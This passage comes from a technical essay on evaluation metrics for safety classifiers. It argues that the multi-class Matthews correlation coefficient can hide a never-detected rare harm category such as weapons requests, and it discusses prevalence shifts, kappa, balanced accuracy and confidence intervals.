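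Any measure must therefore lack at least one of monotonicity, a constant baseline and the distance property. Gösgens and colleagues regard a lack of monotonicity as highly undesirable, since a higher score would then not always mean a better match. Accuracy lacks a constant baseline, and the two-class MCC lacks the distance property. The effect of lacking the distance property is moderate. Suppose a classifier has an MCC of 0.95 against the annotators' labels, and those labels have an MCC of 0.95 against the truth. If the shortfalls from 1 added up, the classifier would have an MCC of at least 0.90 against the truth. But the MCC is a cosine, so the angles add up instead, and two angles of 18.2 degrees guarantee an MCC of only 0.805. Anyone who needs a distance can use the angle itself, but its baseline is only approximately constant.

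Gösgens and colleagues show that, under some smoothness conditions, all two-class measures with every property on their list except distance have the same numerator, n·TP − ab, and differ only in their denominators. The MCC's denominator is a geometric mean. Using a harmonic mean instead gives a symmetric form of balanced accuracy, which has the same properties on the list, so the theorem does not single out the MCC as the best compromise.

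### What the coefficient loses with more classes

Gösgens and colleagues checked whether each measure has each property, both for two classes and for more than two. In the table below, strong monotonicity means that the score also rises when a tester adds a correctly labelled item to the test or removes a wrongly labelled one. The F1 column is for two classes.

| Property | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | MCC |
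|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score only for perfect labels | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lowest score exactly when every label is wrong | yes | no | yes | no | two classes only |
| Same score if the classes swap names | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Same score if true and predicted labels trade places | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Distance | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | two classes only | two classes only |
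| Strong monotonicity | yes | no | yes | no | two classes only |
| Constant baseline | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

With two classes, the MCC lacks only the distance property, but with three or more it also lacks a fixed minimum and both forms of monotonicity. The lack of a fixed minimum matters little, because few people need to compare classifiers that get everything wrong. The lack of monotonicity is more serious, because correcting an error can lower the score. Adding errors can also raise it, as Opitz shows with a small three-class table in *From Bias and Prevalence to Macro F1, Kappa, and MCC*.

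The formal argument for the MCC therefore applies only to two classes, and citing it for a risk classifier with fifteen classes means relying on properties that the coefficient no longer has. Balanced accuracy keeps monotonicity and the constant baseline with any number of classes. It lacks only the distance property and the symmetry between true and predicted labels. An evaluator of a risk classifier has little use for that symmetry, since a missed weapons request and a false alarm have different consequences.

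Opitz explains what balanced accuracy rewards by treating each label as a one-coin bet at fair odds. A correct bet pays the number of items in the test divided by the size of the item's true class. On the constructed test, a correct "weapons" label pays 1,000 coins and a correct "benign" label pays 1.11. The bettor profits only if balanced accuracy is above its baseline. Opitz describes the MCC and kappa, by contrast, as standardized forms of accuracy, in which each correct label adds the same amount to the count c before the formula accounts for the class totals.

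### Cohen's kappa and lopsided labels

Kappa and the MCC have the same numerator when their formulas are written on the same scale. They are equal whenever a classifier assigns each label exactly as often as that class occurs, and otherwise the MCC is further from zero. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, prove the equality for symmetric confusion matrices. On the constructed test, kappa is 0.995 for classifier A and 0.948 for classifier B, so replacing the MCC with kappa would not change their order.

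Delgado and Tibau nevertheless argue that the difference disqualifies kappa. In one of their two-class families, the classifier gets one item right in each class and raises one false alarm, while the number of misses grows. As misses increase from 3 to 99, the MCC falls from −0.25 to −0.49, as it should, but kappa rises from −0.20 to −0.02. In a three-class family, the MCC also falls, from −0.388 to −0.486, while kappa rises from −0.100 to −0.010.

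The examples are correct, but they help little in choosing between two usable classifiers. Both coefficients are negative in every example where they move in opposite directions, so those classifiers are all worse than chance. The test set also changes. In the two-class family, the class with the misses has 4 items at one point and 100 at another. On a fixed two-class test, correcting an error always raises kappa.

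Recent work on ranking is more favorable to kappa. *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking* (2024) proposes axioms that any sensible ranking of classifiers should satisfy. One axiom is that a hybrid that picks one of several classifiers at random for each item should never rank above the best of them or below the worst. For two classes, kappa and balanced accuracy satisfy the axioms as long as the class shares are fixed, which they are when everyone uses the same test set. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification*, use this result to treat kappa as one of a large family of scores, each of which corresponds to a choice of how much the four outcomes matter, but they do not list the MCC among those scores.

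The MCC breaks the rule about hybrids. Suppose that, in a set of 100 harmful and 100 benign items, one classifier flags 50 of the harmful items and nothing else, while another flags all the harmful items and 50 benign ones. Each has an MCC of 0.58. If a coin toss decides which classifier labels each item, the hybrid flags on average 75 harmful and 25 benign items, and its MCC is 0.50, lower than either classifier's. Kappa is 0.50 and balanced accuracy is 0.75 for all three.

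The reason is visible in a formula that *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* derives for two classes. With a items truly in a class and b items labelled as belonging to it,

binary MCC = (sum of the two recalls − 1) × √(a(n − a) / (b(n − b)))

The second factor grows as the predicted labels become more lopsided, so the hybrid loses because it uses the two labels equally often. If an operator assigned a fixed penalty to each miss and each false alarm, the hybrid's total penalty would be exactly the average of its parts' totals, so the MCC cannot represent any such penalties. Someone might still defend the MCC here because every alarm from the cautious classifier is correct and every item that the sensitive one clears is benign, while the hybrid has neither advantage.

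Opitz makes the same criticism of the MCC for any number of classes, arguing that it favours classifiers that use some labels much more than others, whatever the true distribution. A 2017 SemEval competition, in which 37 systems sorted tweets into three kinds of sentiment, provides an example. One system had the highest accuracy of the top eight and fairly even recalls, at 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%. Another had much less even recalls, at 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2%. Their kappas are almost equal, at 0.470 and 0.473, but the MCC is 0.470 for the first system and 0.492 for the second. The first system ranks third of the eight on kappa and fifth on the MCC.

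### How often the measures disagree

These differences matter little if they seldom change a decision. Chicco and Jurman calculated the scores for all 21,084,251 possible two-class matrices with 500 items and found a correlation of 0.92 between the MCC and accuracy, and of 0.78 between the MCC and F1. But they gave every matrix equal weight, including the many with classes of similar size.

Gösgens and colleagues examined the question on a working system, the rain forecasts of the Russian company Yandex. Its model gives a probability of rain for twelve horizons, from ten minutes to two hours ahead. They turned the probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts with six different thresholds, recorded the results for twelve days, and counted how often two measures ranked a pair of thresholds differently.

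| Measures compared | Share of comparisons in which they disagree |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and balanced accuracy | 96.5% |
| MCC and balanced accuracy | 52.0% |
| MCC and accuracy | 44.3% |
| MCC and kappa | 6.7% |
| MCC and F1 | 3.4% |

All six "classifiers" in this test are the same model with different thresholds, so the choice of measure determines how readily the model forecasts rain. Accuracy favours high thresholds, which produce few rain forecasts, while balanced accuracy favours low ones and the MCC falls in between. An operator tuning a harmful-content filter faces the same decision, and changing only the measure could produce a very different filter. The MCC and F1 seldom give different results here, which fits the earlier point that they are similar when the positive class is the smaller one.

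Gösgens and colleagues found similar disagreements with more than two classes when they tested on SST-5, a dataset of film reviews. Its classes differ in size, and the seven algorithms ranked as follows.

| Algorithm | Accuracy | MCC | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair+ELMo | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flair+BERT | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| SVM | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Logistic regression | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
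| FastText | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| VADER | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| TextBlob | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

FastText ranks fifth by accuracy and second by balanced accuracy, a difference large enough to decide whether anyone would consider using it. It ranks fourth by the MCC, which gives the same ranking as accuracy except that FastText and logistic regression swap places. Kappa has the same correction for chance in its numerator, but its ranking matches balanced accuracy's exactly. On this test, then, the MCC's denominator kept its ranking close to accuracy's.

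## How a high coefficient can hide a class that is never detected

Classifier A has a higher MCC than classifier B (0.995 against 0.950) and a higher accuracy, although only B catches the weapons items. For any classifier that gets nearly everything right, the MCC is close to accuracy on a stretched scale, so a class too rare to affect accuracy much has little effect on the MCC either.

### What each error costs

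The coefficient is a fraction, so its shortfall from 1 is the gap between the denominator and the numerator, divided by the denominator.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 10 | 100 |
| Numerator | 18,235,900 | 18,324,800 |
| Denominator | 18,335,579 | 19,294,330 |
| Gap | 99,679 | 969,530 |
| Gap divided by denominator | 0.0054 | 0.0502 |

Each gap is close to the number of errors multiplied by n, the 10,000 items in the test. To see why, recall that the denominator is the geometric mean of n² − Σ a_k² and n² − Σ b_k², where a_k counts the true items of class k and b_k the labels issued for it. If a classifier uses each label about as often as the class occurs, these two quantities are nearly equal, and their ordinary average is a good substitute for the geometric mean. Subtracting the numerator from that average leaves exactly

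n × (number of errors) − ½ Σ (a_k − b_k)²

The second term is only 100 for A and 10,000 for B. The denominator is itself close to n²(1 − Σ p_k²), where p_k is the true share of class k. Dividing one by the other gives an approximation that works for any classifier with few errors:

1 − MCC ≈ (share of items labelled wrongly) / (1 − Σ p_k²)

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which items the classifier got wrong.

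If a classifier assigns every item of a class with prevalence ε to another class and labels everything else correctly, its error rate is ε and its MCC falls by about ε/(1 − Σ p_k²). The divisor is the probability that two items drawn at random from the test belong to different classes. It is only 0.184 on the constructed test, because nine items in ten are benign. Missing the whole weapons class therefore lowers the MCC by about 0.001/0.184, or 0.0054, which agrees with the exact result for A.

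Accuracy falls by only 0.001 for the same failure, so correcting for chance makes the penalty about 5.4 times as large. But the correction increases the penalty for B's false alarms by nearly as much, and the penalty for missing a whole class still shrinks in proportion to the size of the class. If the test had one weapons item instead of ten, missing it would lower the coefficient by about 0.0005. The next table gives exact scores for classifiers that label every item in some classes benign and make no other errors.

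| Classes labelled entirely benign | Items lost | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 10 | 99.9% | 0.995 |
| Self-harm | 290 | 97.1% | 0.833 |
| Weapons and self-harm | 300 | 97.0% | 0.827 |
| Harassment | 700 | 93.0% | 0.542 |
| All three | 1,000 | 90.0% | 0 |

When a classifier stops detecting harassment or self-harm, the coefficient shows the failure much more clearly than accuracy does, so anyone concerned with those two categories has good reason to prefer it. But it changes only in the third decimal place when the classifier stops detecting weapons.

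Under accuracy, B could raise up to nine false alarms and still rank above A, which makes ten errors. Under the MCC, B could raise ten, which would give it a score of 0.99462 against A's 0.99456. With eleven, B would score 0.9941 and rank below A. The correction for chance therefore allows B only one more false alarm than accuracy does, even though B catches every weapons request in the test.

Grandini and colleagues noticed that the multi-class coefficient seems to depend mainly on the number of correct items. They attribute this to the numerator, in which n·c, the number of correct items times the size of the test, outweighs the sum of the products a_k b_k. The observation is right, but the explanation can't be complete, because B has the larger numerator. A's ten extra "benign" labels raise the agreement expected by chance, which lowers its numerator by 89,900. They also make the distribution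 of A's labels more uneven, which lowers its denominator by about 90,200. These two effects nearly cancel, so the difference between the two coefficients comes mostly from the number of errors.

### Why the two-class guarantee does not carry over

With two classes, an MCC of 0.9946 guarantees a recall of at least 98.9% for both. Classifier A, which has more than two classes, has the same MCC but a recall of zero for one of them.

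A binary MCC for weapons against everything else reverses the order, with A at 0 and B at 0.300. The difference lies in how much each class can contribute. The multi-class numerator is a sum with one term per class, n times the correct items of the class minus a_k b_k. The terms for a perfect classifier and for A are:

| Class | Perfect classifier | Share of total | Classifier A |
|---|---|---|---|
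| Benign | 9,000,000 | 48.8% | 8,910,000 |
| Harassment | 6,510,000 | 35.3% | 6,510,000 |
| Self-harm | 2,815,900 | 15.3% | 2,815,900 |
| Weapons | 99,900 | 0.5% | 0 |
| Total | 18,425,800 | | 18,235,900 |

The weapons class contributes at most about half a percent of the total, and the other classes contribute the rest whether or not the classifier finds any weapons items. With two classes, one class can't dominate the total this way, because the two classes' terms are always equal. In the weapons-against-everything test, both terms are 99,900 for a perfect classifier, although one class has 10 items and the other has 9,990. If the classifier labels nothing as weapons, both terms are zero.

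*Pearson-Matthews correlation coefficients for binary and multinary classification and hypothesis testing* (Stoica and Babu, 2023) attributes the same weakness to the use of addition. The first term in the two-class numerator is the number of correct items in one class times the number in the other, so it is zero if either class has no correct items. The multi-class coefficient instead uses a sum over the classes, which changes little when one of its terms is zero.

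Researchers sometimes assume that the multi-class MCC keeps the strengths of the two-class version. *A Comprehensive Case Study on the Performance of Machine Learning Methods* (2024), which sorts images of solar panels into four classes, uses the multi-class MCC and describes it as "robust to great performance on the majority class alone", which would be fair if there were only two classes. The paper lists 174, 14, 0 and 56 correct classifications for the four classes, so its model did not identify a single image of the third class.

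Merging the harm categories restores the guarantee, but only for the merged class. Classifier A's coefficient of 0.994 for harmful against benign content correctly reflects that it finds 990 of the 1,000 harmful items, but the ten it misses are all about weapons.

### Two kinds of mistake with the same score

Suppose a third classifier gets the same ten weapons items wrong but labels them harassment instead of benign. A system that blocks every harmful category would still block these requests, though it would record the wrong reason. With A, the same system would pass all ten to the main model. The MCC is 0.99458 for the third classifier and 0.99456 for A, so both round to 0.9946 at four decimal places.

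The tiny difference comes from the label totals and disappears when those totals agree. For example, two classifiers might each make 30 errors. The first labels ten weapons items as benign, ten benign items as harassment and ten harassment items as weapons. The second labels ten weapons items as harassment, ten harassment items as benign and ten benign items as weapons. Both block ten benign items and let ten harmful ones through. The first lets through weapons items and the second lets through harassment, but both have an MCC of 0.984.

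Accuracy, balanced accuracy and macro-F1 also cannot separate these two classifiers, because both have the same recall and precision for every class. Distinguishing them requires the confusion matrix itself or a measure that gives each kind of error its own weight.

### An extra error that raises the score

Gösgens and colleagues use two confusion matrices for a test of nine items in three classes to prove that the multi-class coefficient lacks monotonicity. The matrices differ in one item of class 2, which the classifier labels correctly in the first matrix and as class 1 in the second.

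| | Labelled 1 | Labelled 2 | Labelled 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First matrix:* class 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| class 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| class 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Second matrix:* class 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| class 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| class 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first matrix three items are correct, the true totals are 1, 7 and 1, and the label totals are 7, 1 and 1. The numerator is 9 × 3 − (7 + 7 + 1), or 12. The denominator is √(30 × 30), or 30, so the MCC is 0.400. In the second matrix two items are correct and the label totals are 8, 0 and 1. The numerator drops to 9 × 2 − (8 + 0 + 1), or 9, but the denominator also drops, to √(30 × 16), or 21.9, so the MCC rises to 0.411.

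The classifier has turned its only correct answer in the largest class into an error, and its score has improved. The numerator fell by 25%, but the denominator fell by 27% because the labels became more lopsided. The small size of the test does not cause this. If every count were a thousand times larger, both scores would be unchanged, and a classifier that stopped finding the 1,000 items it used to find in a class of 7,000 would still raise its score by 0.01.

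This reversal is a different fault from the one that puts A ahead of B. The classifier in the example gets two-thirds of the items wrong, and the class it neglects is the most common one. When the score is close to perfect, every further error lowers the coefficient, but by too little to notice if the class is rare. The reversal matters more when comparing weak classifiers, for example early in development or on a test where they all score poorly.

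### Rare classes when there are only two

The two-class coefficient cannot hide a class that the classifier never detects, but it can still favour a classifier that misses much of the rare class. A table in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* includes two classifiers, each tested on 900 negative and 100 positive items, which can stand here for benign and harmful prompts.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
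|---|---|---|
| Harmful items missed | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| False alarms | 90 of 900 | 0 of 900 |
| Binary MCC | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The two scores are exactly equal, at 3/√19. The binary MCC is the sum of the two recalls minus 1, multiplied by a factor that grows as the classifier's labels become more lopsided. The first classifier has recalls of 100% and 90%, so the sum minus 1 is 0.9, and its factor is 0.76. The second has recalls of 50% and 100%, so the sum minus 1 is only 0.5, but it flags so few items that its factor rises to 1.38.

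Few people running a filter would consider these two classifiers equally good. The second's 50 misses do as much harm as the first's 90 false alarms only if a miss is 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. At any higher ratio the first classifier is better, and at ten to one the second does more than five times as much harm. An evaluator using expected cost would have to state this ratio.

With a rarer class, a detector that misses most of the dangerous items can even score higher than one that catches them all. B catches all ten weapons items but also wrongly labels 100 other items as weapons, so its binary MCC for weapons against everything else is 0.300. A detector that caught only one of the ten and raised no false alarms would score 0.316.

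In *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, Holzmann and Klar (2024) point out a weakness in comparisons like these. Applying several measures to ready-made confusion matrices shows little about the measures' effect, because in practice people use a measure to choose the classifier, which in turn determines the matrix. One should therefore start from the data and ask which classifier each measure would lead people to choose.

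Holzmann and Klar simulated this. They drew 100,000 items from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, one for positives and one for negatives, and fitted a logistic regression, a standard model that outputs a probability for each item. They then chose the threshold with the highest binary MCC, and repeated this with fewer and fewer positives. The distributions stayed the same, so positives did not become harder to distinguish from negatives as they became rarer.

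| Prevalence of positives | Best threshold | Positives found | Negatives cleared | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.426 | 76.7% | 89.9% | 0.665 |
| 10% | 0.358 | 57.9% | 96.4% | 0.570 |
| 5% | 0.267 | 51.3% | 97.6% | 0.497 |
| 2.5% | 0.242 | 39.9% | 98.8% | 0.418 |
| 1% | 0.166 | 31.5% | 99.4% | 0.321 |

Someone who tunes for the MCC therefore misses more than half of the positives the same model could find, only because positives have become rarer. Holzmann and Klar conclude that the MCC, along with kappa and the F-scores, favours classifiers that ignore the minority class.

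Whether this is a fault depends on the application. At a prevalence of 1%, the error rates in the first row would produce about 13 false alarms for every positive found. That might be too many for a bank checking credit applications, but an operator screening for weapons requests might gladly accept them. The low score in the last row also offers some protection, since a reader who sees 0.321 will at least ask what went wrong.

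The multi-class coefficient offers no such protection, and tuning by it leads to more neglect. Take a classifier on the constructed test whose MCC is already about 0.95 and whose labels roughly follow the true frequencies. If all errors were about equally bad, the best label for a doubtful item would be the more likely one. The MCC formula gives nearly the same rule, since relabelling an item from benign to weapons raises the expected score only if the item has at least a 48% chance of being a weapons request. An operator who considers a missed weapons request 20 times as bad as a false alarm should flag any item with more than about a 5% chance. If no weapons request reaches 48%, tuning for the MCC produces classifier A, just as tuning for accuracy can.

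### Reading the score beside the matrix

A defender of the coefficient can reply that no single number should replace the confusion matrix. Opitz advises researchers to report more than one number and, if there are few classes, the recall of each. An evaluator who did this for A would report a recall of zero for "weapons" alongside the coefficient of 0.995, so the high coefficient would not mislead readers.

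The reply works when a person looks at the matrix, but in much of the work on a classifier nobody does. A program may compare hundreds of training runs or thresholds and keep the one with the highest score, and visitors to a leaderboard see a ranking. Holzmann and Klar observe that once a metric is optimized in this way, "it thereby selects the classifier itself". By the time someone examines the matrix, the alternatives that detected the weapons requests may have been discarded.

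Some evidence also suggests that people give a ranking more weight than its makers intended. In Opitz's review of 42 competition papers, 73.8% either gave no argument for their metric or used a stock phrase such as "as is standard". Opitz also counted citations for the eight best systems in the 2017 tweet-sentiment competition. The two joint winners had 555 and 271, and none of the other six had more than 30, although their scores were close. Citations are a very coarse indicator, as Opitz says, and the winners may have earned theirs for other reasons. Still, the figures don't suggest that readers look past the ranking to study the confusion matrices.

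The reply also omits that different summaries lose different information. The plain average of the four recalls would fall by a quarter if one of them were zero, however rare the class. When there are too many classes to list, Opitz suggests reporting how much the score varies between classes, which requires a measure that averages separate class scores. The multi-class MCC is not such an average, so it has no breakdown to report. Reporting the coefficient next to the recall of each class does no harm, but it is a poor basis for choosing which risk classifier to install.

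### When a failing class does show

The penalty depends on the share of errors and the mix of classes, so the coefficient does reveal an undetected class under some conditions. It does this best when the test has a few classes of similar size. If r classes are equally common and the classifier labels every example of one class as one other class, with no other errors, the MCC is √(r(r − 2)/(r² − 1)).

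| Number of equal classes | Accuracy | MCC with one class never detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 66.7% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 15 | 93.3% | 0.93 |

Llama Guard 3 distinguishes fifteen classes, counting "safe". On a balanced test set with that many classes, a classifier can miss one category entirely and still score 0.93. With three or four classes, the score would be too low for anyone to mistake for success. Balancing the test set therefore helps much less when the list of harms is long.

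A failing class also visibly lowers the MCC when errors are widespread. Stoica and Babu generated 100,000 random matrices with 1,000 items in five classes, in which the classifier correctly assigned about 900 items to the first class and detected none from the other four. If the 100 errors are spread evenly over the remaining cells, accuracy is 90% and the MCC is 0.34. Stoica and Babu consider the MCC too optimistic about such classifiers and propose new measures that give them negative scores. But an MCC of 0.34 would alarm most readers. It is low because these classifiers detect none of the smaller classes, so none of those classes raises the sum, whereas in A harassment and self-harm still do.

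The approximation also works in reverse, when the MCC and class sizes are published but the confusion matrix is not. Multiplying 1 − MCC by 1 − Σ p_k² gives roughly the share of items the classifier got wrong, and it could have completely missed any class smaller than that share. For an MCC of 0.95 on a test with the same class mix as the constructed one, this is 0.05 × 0.184, or about 0.9%, so any category with fewer than about 90 items in 10,000 could have a recall of zero.

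## How the mix and size of the test set change the score

So far, each comparison has scored the classifiers on the same test set. Developers usually publish scores from test sets they assembled themselves, often with as many harmful items as benign ones, and then run the classifier on traffic where harm is rare. The MCC can differ greatly between the test set and the traffic even if the classifier's accuracy on each kind of item stays the same.

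### Separating the classifier from the mix

For two classes, the formula that explained the coefficient's preference for lopsided labels also isolates the effect of the mix. Specificity is the recall of the negative class, which for a risk classifier is the share of benign items it leaves alone, and one minus specificity is the false-alarm rate. The number of flagged items, b, is recall × a plus (1 − specificity) × (n − a), which reduces the numerator of the binary MCC, n·TP − ab, to a(n − a)(recall + specificity − 1). With P for the true share of positives, a/n, and R for the share the classifier labels positive, b/n, the coefficient becomes:

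MCC = √(P(1 − P) / (R(1 − R))) × (recall + specificity − 1)

The second factor is called informedness. C. S. Peirce introduced it in 1884, and for two classes it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. It depends only on how the classifier labels the cases in each class. The first factor adds the effect of the class mix, and it is below 1 whenever the classifier's labels are more evenly split than the true ones.

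Suppose a classifier always catches 95% of harmful items and flags 5% of benign ones. Its informedness is 0.90 on any test set, but its MCC changes with the proportion of harmful items.

| Share of items that are harmful | Share flagged | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 95% | 0.90 |
| 7.2% | 11.5% | 60% | 0.73 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 16% | 0.38 |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.13 |
| 0.01% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.04 |

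The 7.2% row uses a real figure, the unsafe share of the Taiwanese data on which *TWGuard* (2026) trained a safety classifier. *TWGuard* deliberately kept this natural mix and found that it gave fewer false alarms but slightly lower recall than a balanced mix.

An MCC of 0.90 on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to performance in deployment. To keep that score at a prevalence of 0.1% with the same recall, the classifier would have to cut its false alarms from one benign item in 20 to about one in 6,000. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that benign prompts often dominate real traffic, so even a modest false-alarm rate can make a safeguard unusable.

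With more than two classes, changing the class mix can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. On the constructed test, classifier A, which misses every weapons item, scores 0.995, and classifier B scores 0.950. If the four classes were equally common and both classifiers kept the same error rates within each class, A would score 0.730 and B 0.996.

Readers also can't compare MCC scores from test sets with different class proportions. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) describes two hypothetical publications about the same task. One reports a classifier with 70% recall and 70% specificity on a balanced dataset, for an MCC of 0.4. The other reports 80% for both on a dataset with 5% positives, for an MCC of 0.3. Someone choosing by the MCC would pick the worse classifier. The better one would have scored 0.6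 on the balanced data, and the worse one only 0.2 on the unbalanced data.

### The dispute over prevalence

Despite that example, Chicco and colleagues count the coefficient's sensitivity to prevalence in its favour. In the case they find most telling, one class has 100,000 items, the other has 10, and the classifier gets 90% of each right. Balanced accuracy is 0.9 and informedness is 0.8, but the MCC is 0.027. All three measures stay the same if the classes swap names, so the ten items can represent weapons requests. The filter then finds nine of them but also flags 10,000 benign items, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is correct, which an operator could not tell from the balanced accuracy alone. High informedness guarantees high recall on both classes but high precision on only one, and when the harm is rare, the alarms are likely to have the low precision.

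The best reply is that the prevalence in a test set is often an accident, as Chicco and colleagues themselves argue. A medical dataset contains the patients the physicians happened to treat and however many healthy controls the researchers added. They write that if this mix doesn't match the population of interest, it may be best to ignore the MCC. Safety benchmarks have the same problem, because whoever builds them decides how many harmful prompts to collect.

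They make two further exceptions, for comparing classifiers across datasets and for judging how close a classifier is to guessing. They illustrate the second with students who copy 25%, 50% or 75% of the answers in a yes-or-no exam and guess the rest. Informedness always equals the share copied, but the MCC can differ from it if the students answer "yes" too often or too rarely. They also recommend other measures when one class matters more than the other. A weapons filter scored on a benchmark falls under at least two of these exceptions.

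Many readers seem to have missed the exceptions. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (Lovell, Capra and colleagues, 2022) observes that the papers by Chicco and co-authors are more nuanced than their titles, and that their citation counts suggest the titles caught on rather than the nuances. It also concludes that a much-repeated description of the MCC, as a balanced measure usable even when the classes have very different sizes, appears to come from Wikipedia's editors.

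A useful classifier can also have a low MCC. Another example from Chicco and colleagues has 101 positives among 100,001 items. The classifier finds 100 of them and wrongly flags 5,000 other items, which gives an MCC of 0.136. A flag raises the probability that an item is positive from 0.1% to 1.9%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.001%. If this classifier were a first stage that sent flagged items to a slower, more careful check, it would clear about 95% of the items and miss one positive.

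In *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, Luciana Ferrer objects to the R(1 − R) in the denominator of the first factor. As the example of the hybrid classifier showed, this term raises the MCC when a classifier gives most items the same label, and the increase can be large. Suppose a test has 500 harmful and 500 benign items. A cautious classifier flags 50 harmful items and no benign ones, while an even-handed one flags 275 harmful items and 225 benign ones. Both have an informedness of 0.1, but the MCC is 0.23 for the cautious classifier and 0.10 for the even-handed one.

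At equal informedness, the coefficient is higher for the classifier with more lopsided decisions, even when most of those decisions go to the rarer class. On a test where only 10% of the items are harmful, a classifier that flags 91% of the items scores 0.10, while one with the same informedness that flags 51% scores 0.06. Ferrer sees no reason to reward lopsided decisions, because how often a system makes a certain decision is neither good nor bad in itself.

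The defence from the hybrid example also applies here, because each lopsided classifier issues one label that people can trust. All 50 of the cautious classifier's alarms are correct, compared with 55% of the even-handed classifier's. A moderator who has to act on every alarm will value that.

That shows the reward isn't arbitrary, but not that it's the right size. The cautious classifier misses 450 of 500 harmful items, and hardly anyone running a weapons filter would accept that in return for few false alarms. The MCC formula fixes how misses are weighed against false alarms. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends against the MCC altogether and prefers expected cost, which lets the evaluator choose that weighting.

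Much of the disagreement disappears if evaluators publish the recall, the false-alarm rate, the prevalence and the number of items. For two classes, these four numbers are enough to rebuild the whole confusion matrix. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) agrees with the MCC's defenders that recall and specificity alone give only a partial picture, because they ignore prevalence.

### Recalculating the matrix for deployment

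An evaluator can replace the benchmark's mix of classes with the one expected in use, for any number of classes. Dividing each row of the confusion matrix by its total gives the share of that class's items that received each label. Multiplying those shares by the number of items of that class expected in deployment gives a new matrix, which the evaluator can use to calculate any measure.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items in each of four classes, and the operator expects traffic with the mix of the constructed test.

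| True class | Labelled benign | Labelled harassment | Labelled self-harm | Labelled weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmark:* benign | 95 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| harassment | 8 | 90 | 2 | 0 |
| self-harm | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| weapons | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| *Deployment:* benign | 8,550 | 270 | 90 | 90 |
| harassment | 56 | 630 | 14 | 0 |
| self-harm | 29 | 0 | 261 | 0 |
| weapons | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Accuracy rises from 88.8% to 94.5%, because most traffic is benign and the classifier does best on benign items. The multi-class MCC falls from 0.856 to 0.755. The precision of the "weapons" label falls from 98.8% to 8.2%. The classifier still catches 80% of weapons requests, but it now mistakes 90 benign items for weapons requests, up from one in the benchmark.

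Some recent evaluations already do this for precision. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring with language models, reports the miss rate together with the precision at an assumed deployment prevalence π:

precision at π = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity))

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and passes 99.9% of benign interactions. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, the defence's precision is 47.4%. Operators rarely know the true attack rate, so the paper recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible rates, and separately for situations with different rates, such as different kinds of requested action. It also suggests checking interactions only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of interactions.

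The recalculation assumes what statisticians call prior probability shift. *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019) defines this as a change in class frequencies between two populations while the distribution of items within each class stays the same. Both weapons requests and benign prompts in deployment would therefore have to resemble those in the benchmark.

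Both halves of the assumption are doubtful for a risk classifier. People who want to get past a filter change their wording until it works, and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* cites work in which detectors of malicious prompts did noticeably worse on attack families outside their usual tests. The benign half is easier to correct because ordinary traffic is plentiful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* advises estimating the pass rate for benign interactions from the deployment's own traffic or adjusting it to match. Recall on rare attacks can't be corrected this way, so a recalculated matrix is best read as an estimate of what would happen if real attacks resembled those in the benchmark.

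People who deploy classifiers in medicine face the same problem. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) notes that researchers have focused on new training methods and network designs, and have paid little attention to differences in class frequencies.

### How precisely a test measures the coefficient

Even a test set with the right mix is only a sample, and another sample of the same size would give slightly different counts and therefore a different MCC. Tamura and colleagues used the delta method, a standard technique, to work out how large the difference is likely to be for the multi-class coefficient.

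The idea is to treat the coefficient as a straight-line function of the confusion matrix for small changes. Let p_ij be the share of all items that belong to class i and receive label j. Calculus gives a slope A_ij for each cell, the rate at which the MCC changes as that cell's share grows. The variance of the MCC is then approximately

(Σ p_ij A_ij² − (Σ p_ij A_ij)²) / n

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side of the observed MCC. Such an interval is symmetric, which suits a coefficient near 1 badly, because there is more room for error below it than above. A refinement due to the statistician R. A. Fisher first converts the MCC to z = ½ ln((1 + MCC)/(1 − MCC)), which has no upper limit, calculates the interval for z, and converts its ends back.

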